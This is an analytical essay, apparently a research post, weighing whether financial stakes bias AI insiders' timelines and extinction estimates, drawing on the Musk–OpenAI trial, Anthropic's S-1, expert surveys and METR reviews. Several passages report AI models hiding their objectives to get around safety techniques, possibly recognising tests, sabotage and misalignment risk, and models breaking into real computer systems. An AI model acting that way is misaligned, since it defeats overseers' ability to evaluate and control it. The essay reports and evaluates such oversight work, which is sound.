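Some reports made the entry sound worse than it was. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* says Brockman called his commitment to the nonprofit "a lie", but leaves out the condition he attached. In the full sentence, he could be warning himself not to make a promise he might break. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's side had picked a few lines from hundreds of pages of private reflection. The judge nevertheless found that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", and let the case go to trial.

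The journal entries are good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich, and fairly good evidence that he was prepared to mislead a donor about OpenAI's structure. He was not writing in them about when AGI would arrive or whether it might kill everyone. About ten months before he asked himself how to reach $1 billion, he told the Senate that AGI was 10 to 100 years away. The journal would show that he misreported his timeline only if it contained a different one.

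A listener can still reasonably trust him less. Someone who misleads a donor when it benefits him may also mislead the public, so the listener should think it more likely that he says what suits him regardless of what he believes. How much more likely is unclear, because many people would shade the truth in a business negotiation but not about the end of the world.

The founders' early emails, which also became public through the dispute, deal more directly with risk. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. In September 2017, the month of Brockman's entry about $1 billion, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk for himself and Brockman. He said they feared an "AGI dictatorship" and didn't want to create a structure that would let Musk become the dictator.

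These emails suggest that the founders took AGI seriously in private and that Brockman could worry about it while hoping to get rich. But Musk was already famous for his fear of AI, so Altman had a reason to sound worried when seeking his support, and talk of dictatorship was a useful argument for refusing Musk control. Brockman's diary is better evidence than a letter to a donor, but what has emerged from it so far is more about money than danger.

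Musk's private messages match what he says in public. When Altman complained in February 2023 about Musk's attacks on OpenAI, Musk replied by text that "the fate of civilization is at stake". He founded a competing AI company later that year, so he also had a commercial reason to dislike OpenAI.

In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told employees in an internal memo that Anthropic's story relied on fear, restriction and the belief that a few elites should be in charge of AI. She predicted that "our positive message will win over time", according to Platformer. She evidently didn't think that fear would sell better. Five months later OpenAI's chief executive was talking about slowing down, which counts against the view that his warnings are part of a sales strategy.

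The trial began in April 2026 and was about broken promises to a charity. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions and reverse OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. Both men were still speaking for the company at the end of November. A ruling on whether they had deceived Musk wouldn't show what they believed about AI, and his lawyers had little reason to search Brockman's journal for risk estimates. So the lack of a damaging quotation about risk is only weak evidence that Brockman never wrote one.

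### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe what could go wrong. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the sentence that made headlines, which says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build and run it with appropriate safeguards. The sentence is more careful than most of the headlines about it. It gives no probability or date, and it reports these concerns without saying that the company shares them.

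The State of AI, a little-known news site, argues that a warning in a prospectus counts for more than one in an essay or an interview. Talking about extinction had carried little risk for Anthropic and helped its brand, according to the site, but a company can be sued over what it tells investors. The law does discourage lying in a prospectus, but it discourages exaggerating a danger much less than leaving one out.

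Under US law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the filing contained an important false statement or omitted an important fact. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. If a disaster happens and the filing never mentioned it, they have a case, whereas nobody loses money because a disaster on the list failed to happen. Suppose managers see a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI accident that would otherwise expose them to $10 billion in claims. A sentence of warning that prevented those claims would be worth $10 million to them, even though they thought the accident extremely unlikely. (The protection is for accidents that leave some shareholders alive to sue.)

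Anthropic's lawyers had little choice but to include the warning, because Amodei had publicly estimated the risk at 10% to 25% and a shareholder's lawyer would have quoted him if the filing had ignored the subject. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) already included a joke about how the lawyers would word the warning. Suppose a company would have a 99% chance of including it if its managers believed in the danger, and a 95% chance if they privately thought the danger was nonsense. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.04, so a reader who thought there was a 30% chance that the managers were worried should raise that estimate to 31%.

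More specific admissions are better evidence. The S-1 says that Anthropic's most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical or biological weapons. According to Nolan, it also says that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident. Customers and regulators could use the statements about existing models against the company, and outsiders can test at least some of them.

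The same document also promotes the company. It describes AI as among "the most consequential technologies in human history" and predicts that AI will rapidly transform every part of the economy. An investor could read it as a promise of enormous growth with a warning attached. The law restricts how enthusiastically a company can promote its shares before a sale. Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft on June 1, so some of its sober tone that autumn may have come from legal advice.

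Anthropic amended the filing on November 10 to say that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is stronger evidence of the company's timelines than the line about existential risk is of its risk estimates, because exaggerating progress carries more legal risk. Investors who bought shares expecting faster progress might sue if the company had no good basis for the claim. The statement is still convenient, since a company whose products will improve faster is worth more. It also came five days after the evaluation group METR published its own findings on the company's acceleration.

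Other companies' filings could help show whether such warnings reflect belief or legal habit. OpenAI's June filing was confidential, so outsiders could not use it for comparison at the time. SpaceX, which merged with Musk's xAI in February, has also filed to sell shares, and its lawyers had to consider that Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Similar warnings from all three companies would mostly show that lawyers protect clients whose leaders have talked about extinction. An equally detailed warning from Nvidia would be more surprising, because Jensen Huang has never said anything similar that a shareholder's lawyer could quote.

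## Whether people without a financial stake give different estimates

Anthropic warned investors under its own name, and Sam Altman testified under his. People who answer a survey anonymously can't impress an investor or annoy a regulator with their answers. If company researchers still gave lower risk estimates or earlier dates than university researchers in such a survey, lying to the public would be an unlikely explanation, but motivated reasoning, selection and better information would all remain possible.

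### Researchers in industry and academia

In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered each person $50 and described the topic vaguely, to avoid hearing mainly from people with strong views about AI risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people answered, 15% of those with working addresses.

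One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report a median of 5% in both industry and academia.

For another question, respondents were told to assume that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, was again 5% in both sectors. Industry researchers were slightly more optimistic about "extremely good" outcomes, giving them a median of 12.75%, compared with 10% in academia.

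The wording of the question affected estimates more than the respondent's employer did. Some respondents gave the probability that humans would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. This is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the 5% median for the broader question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the broad finding is still solid, because each person answered two such questions and three of the four versions had a median of 5%.

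There is less evidence on timelines. Grace and colleagues checked whether people's backgrounds were associated with when they expected machines to outperform humans at every task. Most background characteristics had no clear association, but they don't report separate dates for industry and academia. The wording of the question had a large effect here too. People asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while answers from people asked for probabilities by fixed years implied 34 years.

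These results count against the simple theory that anyone who works for a company thinks AI is safe. They are much weaker evidence about people with shares in frontier labs, because "industry" also includes engineers at banks and carmakers. Suppose one in ten industry respondents worked at a frontier lab and put the risk at 8% on average, while everyone else averaged 16%. The industry average would be 15.2%, which is too close to 16% to show that the lab staff had given half the usual estimate.

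Industry researchers were also less likely to take part. In a check of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't, they were only 61% as common among the respondents. If the most optimistic company researchers were too busy to answer, or their employers discouraged it, the survey would miss them. (The survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also finance work on AI safety.)

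Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Over the same period, their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%. Researchers as a group therefore moved towards shorter timelines without becoming more worried. Presumably few of them owned shares in a frontier lab, so the combination of shorter timelines and low risk estimates isn't confined to people with a large financial stake.

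AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next survey in the series, from 2024, and sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The summary doesn't divide the answers by employer, so it can't be used to update the comparison between sectors.

### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey of the beliefs behind researchers' estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and the 111 who responded rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

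Average agreement with the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 in academia and 1.57 among safety researchers. Critics of the industry would expect industry to score higher than academia, but the gap is small. The published averages are consistent with about 14 people in industry and seven safety researchers, and with so few people, a difference of 0.3 could easily be chance.

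Safety researchers differed from academics by 1.7 points, more than five times as much. Selection is a more plausible explanation for that than chance, because most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, the same one that Field belonged to. An older survey of 44 people has a similar pattern. According to a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, staff at the safety nonprofit MIRI gave much higher estimates than the others. Their salaries depend on concern about AI, but most of them presumably took the job because they were already worried.

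Field found two clusters of beliefs among experts. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and tended to want AGI soon. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and preferred to wait. This resembles the split within the industry, although two-thirds of the respondents were academics. However, this finding is about how soon experts wanted AGI, which may differ from how soon they expected it.

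Lack of knowledge could explain part of the disagreement. The least concerned experts knew the least about safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain these concepts better. That may help, but lack of concern could also explain the lack of knowledge, since people who dismiss the first argument they read are unlikely to read more.

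### How much outsiders disagree

People with no stake in AI disagree substantially about its risks, so critics cannot easily use the survey evidence to measure how far the labs depart from their views. The lowest estimates come from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 project in which 88 superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for AI causing human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%.

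At the other extreme, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) describes an audience that answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers did in 2023. Before the event, the audience's median estimate was between 40% and 60%. These people had chosen to attend an event about the danger, and they answered more than two years later. The superforecasters also answered a narrower question, which covered only extinction and only this century. Even so, the audience's median is more than a hundred times the superforecasters', and neither group has an obvious financial reason for its answer.

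Computer science professors are perhaps the fairest comparison with lab researchers. In a 2023 survey of 216 of them, also cited by Grace and colleagues, 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. The survey question didn't mention extinction, so a professor who put the risk of extinction at 10% could still have answered that she was optimistic. Some professors also have a stake in AI, since they consult for AI companies or depend on them for research money and computing power.

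Outsiders' timelines have moved closer to the industry's. On Metaculus, a forecasting website open to the public, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025. Most of these forecasters gain nothing if a lab's shares rise. However, they may have taken some of their evidence from the labs' own announcements, in which case their agreement with the industry is not fully independent.

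The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, repeatedly surveys a panel of experts about AI. One result was easy to misread. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute had presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. The figure was actually the experts' prediction of the share of the panel that would later call this scenario the closest match to what had happened, and the institute corrected its report after critics objected.

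An average answer of 23% could reflect very different beliefs. Every expert might be certain that progress would be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Or every expert might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel would call it rapid. A critic who set this figure beside a lab leader's probability would be comparing an expected share of experts with a probability.

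### What lab researchers say in interviews

The best recent comparison between frontier labs and universities is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). It reports on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and several universities. The academics were more sceptical than those at the labs that AI would improve itself explosively.

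That fits the claim that a stake in AI makes progress seem faster. But 20 of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, so the lab researchers can't generally have dismissed the danger. On this evidence, working at a lab is much more clearly linked to expecting faster progress than to giving a low risk estimate. The sample is tiny, though, and people who agree to a long interview may be more worried than their colleagues.

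Academics may also be more cautious for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, recalls a meeting between academics and futurists less than a decade ago, where a young woman seriously asked the author when the intelligence explosion would happen. The academics disliked such speculation, still wary after the field's earlier broken promises. The essay says academics are still a bit more cautious today. If so, their caution explains part of the gap in timelines, and critics can't assume that academics' dates are unbiased.

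The surveys by Grace and colleagues and by Field compare people by type of employer, not by whether they own shares in an AI lab. Employer type is a poor substitute because a new engineer with no vested shares and a founder with billions of dollars both count as "industry". The surveys therefore barely test whether a larger financial stake makes people more optimistic, and they could find no difference between sectors even if it did.

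### People whose stake changed

Following one person through a change of job avoids some of these problems. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after ten years there. He said he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider how it would affect Google, though he also said the company had acted responsibly. Taken alone, his public statements about leaving fit the theory that a job at an AI company keeps people quiet.

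By his own account, however, he changed his mind while he still worked at Google. He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but in his last months there he came to think it could be much closer. His financial stake didn't stop him from becoming more worried, and at most his job affected how freely he talked about it.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and quit in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, even though his shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he kept his.

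Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. He had been writing about short timelines before he joined OpenAI, so he evidently didn't get his views from his job, and he didn't moderate them when he stood to lose his shares.

Others changed jobs but kept a financial stake in AI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to new products. He joined Anthropic the same month. He remained worried about the danger, and he now held shares in Anthropic instead of OpenAI.

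Some people with high estimates have moved into the industry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, at 50%. He joined Anthropic in early 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The list doesn't date its estimates, so it doesn't show whether his changed when he joined. It gives 46% for Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, but that figure covers any way that humanity might irreversibly damage its future soon after building powerful AI. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He has continued to warn about superintelligence since joining the board.

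Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, left in February 2024 and said that he did not leave because of any particular event or drama. In October 2025 he said AGI was still about a decade away, much later than many lab leaders estimate. There is no private estimate from his time at OpenAI to compare this with, so it is unclear whether leaving made him more realistic or he had thought the same all along.

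Departures like Karpathy's get far less attention than those of people who are alarmed. Suppose 100 people leave a lab in a year, and ten of them are worried about extinction. If journalists write about five of those ten and only one of the other 90, then 83% of the leavers in the news are worried, compared with 10% of all leavers. Agreements like OpenAI's have the opposite effect because they keep worried people quiet. An outsider who counts public resignations therefore can't tell whether worried people are overrepresented or underrepresented among them.

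### What giving up shares proves

Talk is cheap, but shares are not, so an employee who gives them up can show that she means what she says. She shows it only if an employee who didn't believe the warning would have kept the shares. Let V be their value, p the chance that she will really lose them, g what she gains from speaking out in other ways, such as fame or a book contract, and w what it is worth to her to warn people of a danger she believes in. An insincere employee has no w. The act separates the two when

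g < p × V < g + w.

If Kokotajlo thought he had an 80% chance of losing his $1.7 million, refusing to sign had an expected cost of $1.36 million. Few people could have counted on earning that much from the publicity. If he was confident that OpenAI would back down and put his chance of losing the money at 10%, the expected cost was only $170,000, and an ambitious person might have taken that gamble without believing what he said. It doesn't matter that he kept the shares, because he didn't know he would when he refused.

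The size of the loss also has to be judged against what a person has. Losing 85% of a family's wealth is a much stronger signal than the same sum would be from a billionaire. Hinton was wealthy and old enough to retire, so leaving Google cost him relatively little, and his departure says less about his sincerity than Kokotajlo's refusal does. (Jacob Coxon also gave up shares when he left Anthropic, but his had not yet vested.)

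Kokotajlo's sacrifice kept him free to criticise OpenAI. That is good evidence that he thought the company deserved criticism, but someone who considered its managers dishonest and its technology harmless might have made the same sacrifice. It therefore supports his 70% estimate only indirectly, by showing that he seems willing to pay to speak his mind.

A sincere estimate can still be inaccurate, and a public resignation may be only weak evidence about the risk from AI. Imagine a lab of 1,000 people who disagree widely about that risk. Ten of them are extremely worried if the true risk is low, and 30 are if it is high. Each extremely worried person has a 10% chance of resigning in public, so the chance of at least one such resignation is 65% if the risk is low (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 96% if it is high (1 − 0.9³⁰). The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, so a listener who began with a 30% chance of high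 risk should raise it to 39%, even if she is certain that the person who resigned was sincere.

An employee's decision to stay at an AI company or keep her shares is weak evidence of how risky she thinks AI is. She might stay because she thinks the risk is tiny, because she hopes to reduce it, or because she needs the salary. Selling shares isn't clear evidence that she thinks the risk is high, since anyone whose savings are all in one company has good reason to sell some.

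### Why a gap between groups doesn't identify its cause

Suppose a good survey found that lab employees put the risk at 6% on average and equally qualified outsiders put it at 12%. That wouldn't by itself show that money caused the gap, as critics would probably claim, because the two groups differ in at least three ways: lab employees have shares, they chose to work at a lab, and they have seen models that outsiders haven't.

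Any one of these could produce the whole gap. If the unreleased models are easier to control than outsiders think, the outsiders are the ones who should change their estimate.

The causes can also offset each other. Employees might give estimates three points lower than outsiders because of who applies, another five points lower because they own shares, and two points higher because the latest models alarm them. The gap would still be six points (3 + 5 − 2), although money would account for five of them. For the same reason, a survey that found no gap wouldn't show that financial stakes have no effect. If owning shares lowered estimates by four points and alarm about the latest models raised them by four, lab employees and outsiders would give identical answers. Offsetting effects like these could explain the equal medians in the 2023 survey.

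Sarma et al. observed that even colleagues with the same data disagree widely, so a few quotations from each side can't show the typical difference between people with shares and people without.

### Asking the same people three times

A researcher could separate these causes by asking the same people for their timelines and risk estimates before they join a lab, while they work there, and after they have left and sold their shares. At the same times, she would ask a second group, made up of outside safety testers who see the same unreleased models but receive no shares. The averages below are invented.

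| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employees with shares | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Outside testers without shares | 14% | 13% | 13% |

The employees' and testers' estimates differ by six points before either group has shares or inside information, so those six points are a selection effect. The testers' estimates then fall by one point, which suggests that the models were slightly less frightening than people had expected. The employees' estimates fall by three points, two more than the testers', and new information doesn't explain those two.

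Those two points might come from the employees' shares, or from their worrying less because their colleagues seemed relaxed. In the third survey, the employees' average rises by two points after they sell their shares, while the testers' doesn't change, so money is the more likely cause. If the employees' average had stayed at 5%, their colleagues' influence would have been more plausible, although people may also keep a comfortable belief out of habit or pride.

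Employees who choose when to sell their shares may do so after changing their minds, so a date they can't choose would again make a fairer test. When a company first sells shares to the public, it usually bars its staff from selling theirs for several months. Researchers could use Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 to survey its employees before they are free to sell and again afterwards, and compare those who received many shares with those who received few.

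Employees would have to trust that their answers were anonymous. One old survey method hides each employee's view even from the person asking. Each employee secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she says truthfully whether she puts the risk above 10%, and if it lands tails, she says "yes" whatever she thinks. A single "yes" therefore doesn't reveal her view, but about half of all employees will say "yes" because of the coin. If 60% say "yes", the true share is about 20%, since (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. If this share were much higher than the share who put the risk above 10% under their own names, some staff would be strategically misreporting their estimates when named.

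Following the same people also makes the study much smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d percentage points between two groups, by the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher needs roughly

n = 2 × (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

people in each group, where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found a standard deviation of 23 points for the main extinction question. Detecting a two-point difference in a single survey would therefore take about 2,100 people per group. People's estimates probably change much less over time than they differ from one another. If the changes had a standard deviation of ten points, about 390 people per group would be enough.

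The researcher would have to keep surveying people who quit, or she would mistake the departure of worried staff for a change in employees' views. She would also need to survey people before they were hired, perhaps by starting with doctoral students and waiting to see who joined a lab.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already surveys the same experts repeatedly, so it could do some of this if it recorded their shareholdings and job changes. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Whoever runs these surveys should likewise be independent of the labs, because a lab that surveyed its own staff would be tempted to publish only flattering results.

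## Checking the estimates against outcomes and independent reviews

A survey can show that lab researchers expect faster progress than academics do, but finding out who is right means waiting for the outcomes. Enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts that lab leaders and their critics made in recent years. Nobody can check a p(doom) in the same way, but companies also make narrower claims about the danger of their current models, and outside reviewers have begun to test those.

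### Why dates are easier to check than extinction

Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 90% chance of passing a certain test by the end of next year, and another gives it 10%. Whether or not it passes, one of them will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability the other did, so a year is long enough to learn a lot about whom to trust.

Suppose one of them gives AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade, and the other gives it 1%. If humanity survives, the pessimist gave that outcome a 90% chance and the optimist gave it 99%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. A listener who trusted them equally at the start should then favor the optimist by 52% to 48%. She would have to watch humanity survive about 24 such decades to favor the optimist by ten to one (1.1²⁴ ≈ 10). If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

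### How the forecasts turned out

Dario Amodei made several checkable forecasts in an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and thought it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. He was also 70% to 80% confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. About a year later, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. He thought the Nobel-level models were likely to arrive if current trends held for another year or two.

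Some forecasters outside the labs underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her January forecast of the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. Length is the time a human expert would need. The best model could then complete tasks of about five hours, and she expected 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, more than half of the year's expected progress when measured in doublings. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours), but she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

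Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the labs, expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In November the evaluation group METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7.

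The table adds forecasts by Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Andrej Karpathy and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans within about five years | Wrong |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any human around the end of 2025 | Wrong by most definitions |
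| Amodei, October 2024 | AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as 2026, or possibly much later | Almost impossible to get wrong |
| Amodei, early 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within six months | Too early |
| Amodei, early 2025 | AI may write essentially all code within a year | Too early, though AI now writes most code at the leading labs |
| Amodei, early 2025 | Nobel-level models in many fields within two to four years | Not yet due |
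| Altman, June 2025 | AI that can produce new insights, probably in 2026 | Right, since AI has proved famous open theorems |
| Altman, October 2025 | An AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028 | Intern arguable, researcher not yet due |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Right by most definitions |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI about a decade away | Not yet due |
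| Cotra, January 2026 | AI completes 24-hour software tasks half the time by the end of 2026 | Looked too slow by March |
| Greenblatt, for 2026 | AI speeds up AI progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times | Too slow |

When the lab leaders' forecasts were wrong, they were too early. Amodei didn't say whose code his 90% forecast covered, but it was too high for the industry as a whole, since AI was generating only about half of Google's new code even in 2026. Since 2024, Musk has kept predicting that AI will be smarter than any human in about one or two years.

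A small exaggeration can still be profitable, since at the 20% yearly return used earlier, moving AGI one year closer makes it worth a fifth more today. But critics charged that the industry presents a distant or imaginary machine as imminent, and the record is hard to reconcile with that. Amodei expected AI to take over programming quickly, and at the leading labs it largely has.

Cotra and Greenblatt, the outsiders, both work on AI safety, which seems more urgent if timelines are short. Yet both expected slower progress than occurred, so a wish to sound alarming can't explain their errors. The pattern could still be partly luck, because it rests on only a handful of forecasts, gathered without a systematic search for others.

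### What an accurate forecast says about its motive

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a founder would predict an early date whatever the evidence. Suppose also that the founder's forecasts come true 70% of the time if she follows the evidence and 40% of the time if she is only trying to sell. One correct forecast should then lower the listener's estimate from 50% to 36%. Five correct forecasts would lower it to about 6% if they were independent.

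Forecasts about code, mathematics and research usually aren't independent, because they all depend largely on whether bigger models keep getting better. If they do, someone who says "soon" about everything will be right every time, so five correct forecasts are little more evidence of her judgment than one. A forecaster who correctly predicts that one ability will come soon and another won't gives much stronger evidence that she was following the facts.

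A founder can also help her own forecast come true. Investors who believe it pay for the chips that make it more likely, and Altman's date for an AI research intern was a goal OpenAI had set for itself. A founder may also have seen unreleased models, so she could know her forecast was sound and still publish it only to raise money. Accuracy shows that she had good information or good luck, but we can't infer her motive from either.

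It does matter for how outsiders should treat her next forecast. Mowshowitz complains that METR's findings surprised many people even though insiders at the labs had been saying much the same for some time. Anyone who dismissed those insiders because they held shares would have been further from the truth about the pace of progress than someone who believed them.

Several outsiders have since changed their forecasts. Lifland and colleagues now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster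 Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many sceptics remain. It will soon be possible to check the forecasts for 2027 against outcomes.

### What reviewers found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It raised the rating about ten weeks before it published its S-1, which a company interested only in reassuring people would not have done.

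METR then checked the August rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

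An outside group reached the same rating, which is weak evidence against the charge that Anthropic understates the overall risk. The review fits better with a subtler bias, in which a company reaches a reasonable conclusion but gives its own work too much of the credit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges some of the same weaknesses. It lists as limitations that the company's models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes and may recognize tests more often than it believes.

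METR's reason for agreeing also matters for anyone who combines a short timeline with a low risk estimate. If today's models are safe mainly because they are weak, we can infer little from their safety record about AGI, which by definition won't be weak. The shorter the timeline, the sooner models will stop being safe for this reason. If they would need two more years of progress at the old pace before they could cause a catastrophe, they would need only one at twice that pace.

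METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in May, in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the company's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

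A March review by METR (2026) was less critical, finding that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly in a report on the danger of sabotage by the same model.

### A factor of just under two

The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This is a better test of bias because the company gave the public and METR different versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster thanks to AI, but less than twice as fast. In the private version, the company's best guess was a factor only slightly below two. It suspected that even this was too high, but called a true figure above two "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

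The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because 2 was the threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

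If Anthropic had mainly wanted investors to believe in a short timeline, "about two" would have been the better number to publish. It chose the more cautious description, which made its models look further from the danger threshold. This choice favoured a low risk estimate and a later date, the opposite of what one would expect from a company that sells its products through alarm. The description was also literally defensible. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the amended version of November 10 that it had met it.

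Other oversights support the same conclusion as the missing survey answer. Anthropic overlooked an eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters and later revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons because of it. It also initially missed one of the incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then discovered a fourth only while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

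If a company's errors were as likely to exaggerate the danger as to understate it, four in a row would all understate it only one time in sixteen. But reviewers look harder for dangers that a company missed than for dangers it overstated, so four understatements in a row are less surprising than that. Anthropic also disclosed two of the four itself. The fourth incident suggests that an outside review can be useful before the reviewer has read anything, because the company has to put its records in order.

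### What the redactions hide

METR's November estimate came from its closest look inside an AI company so far. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

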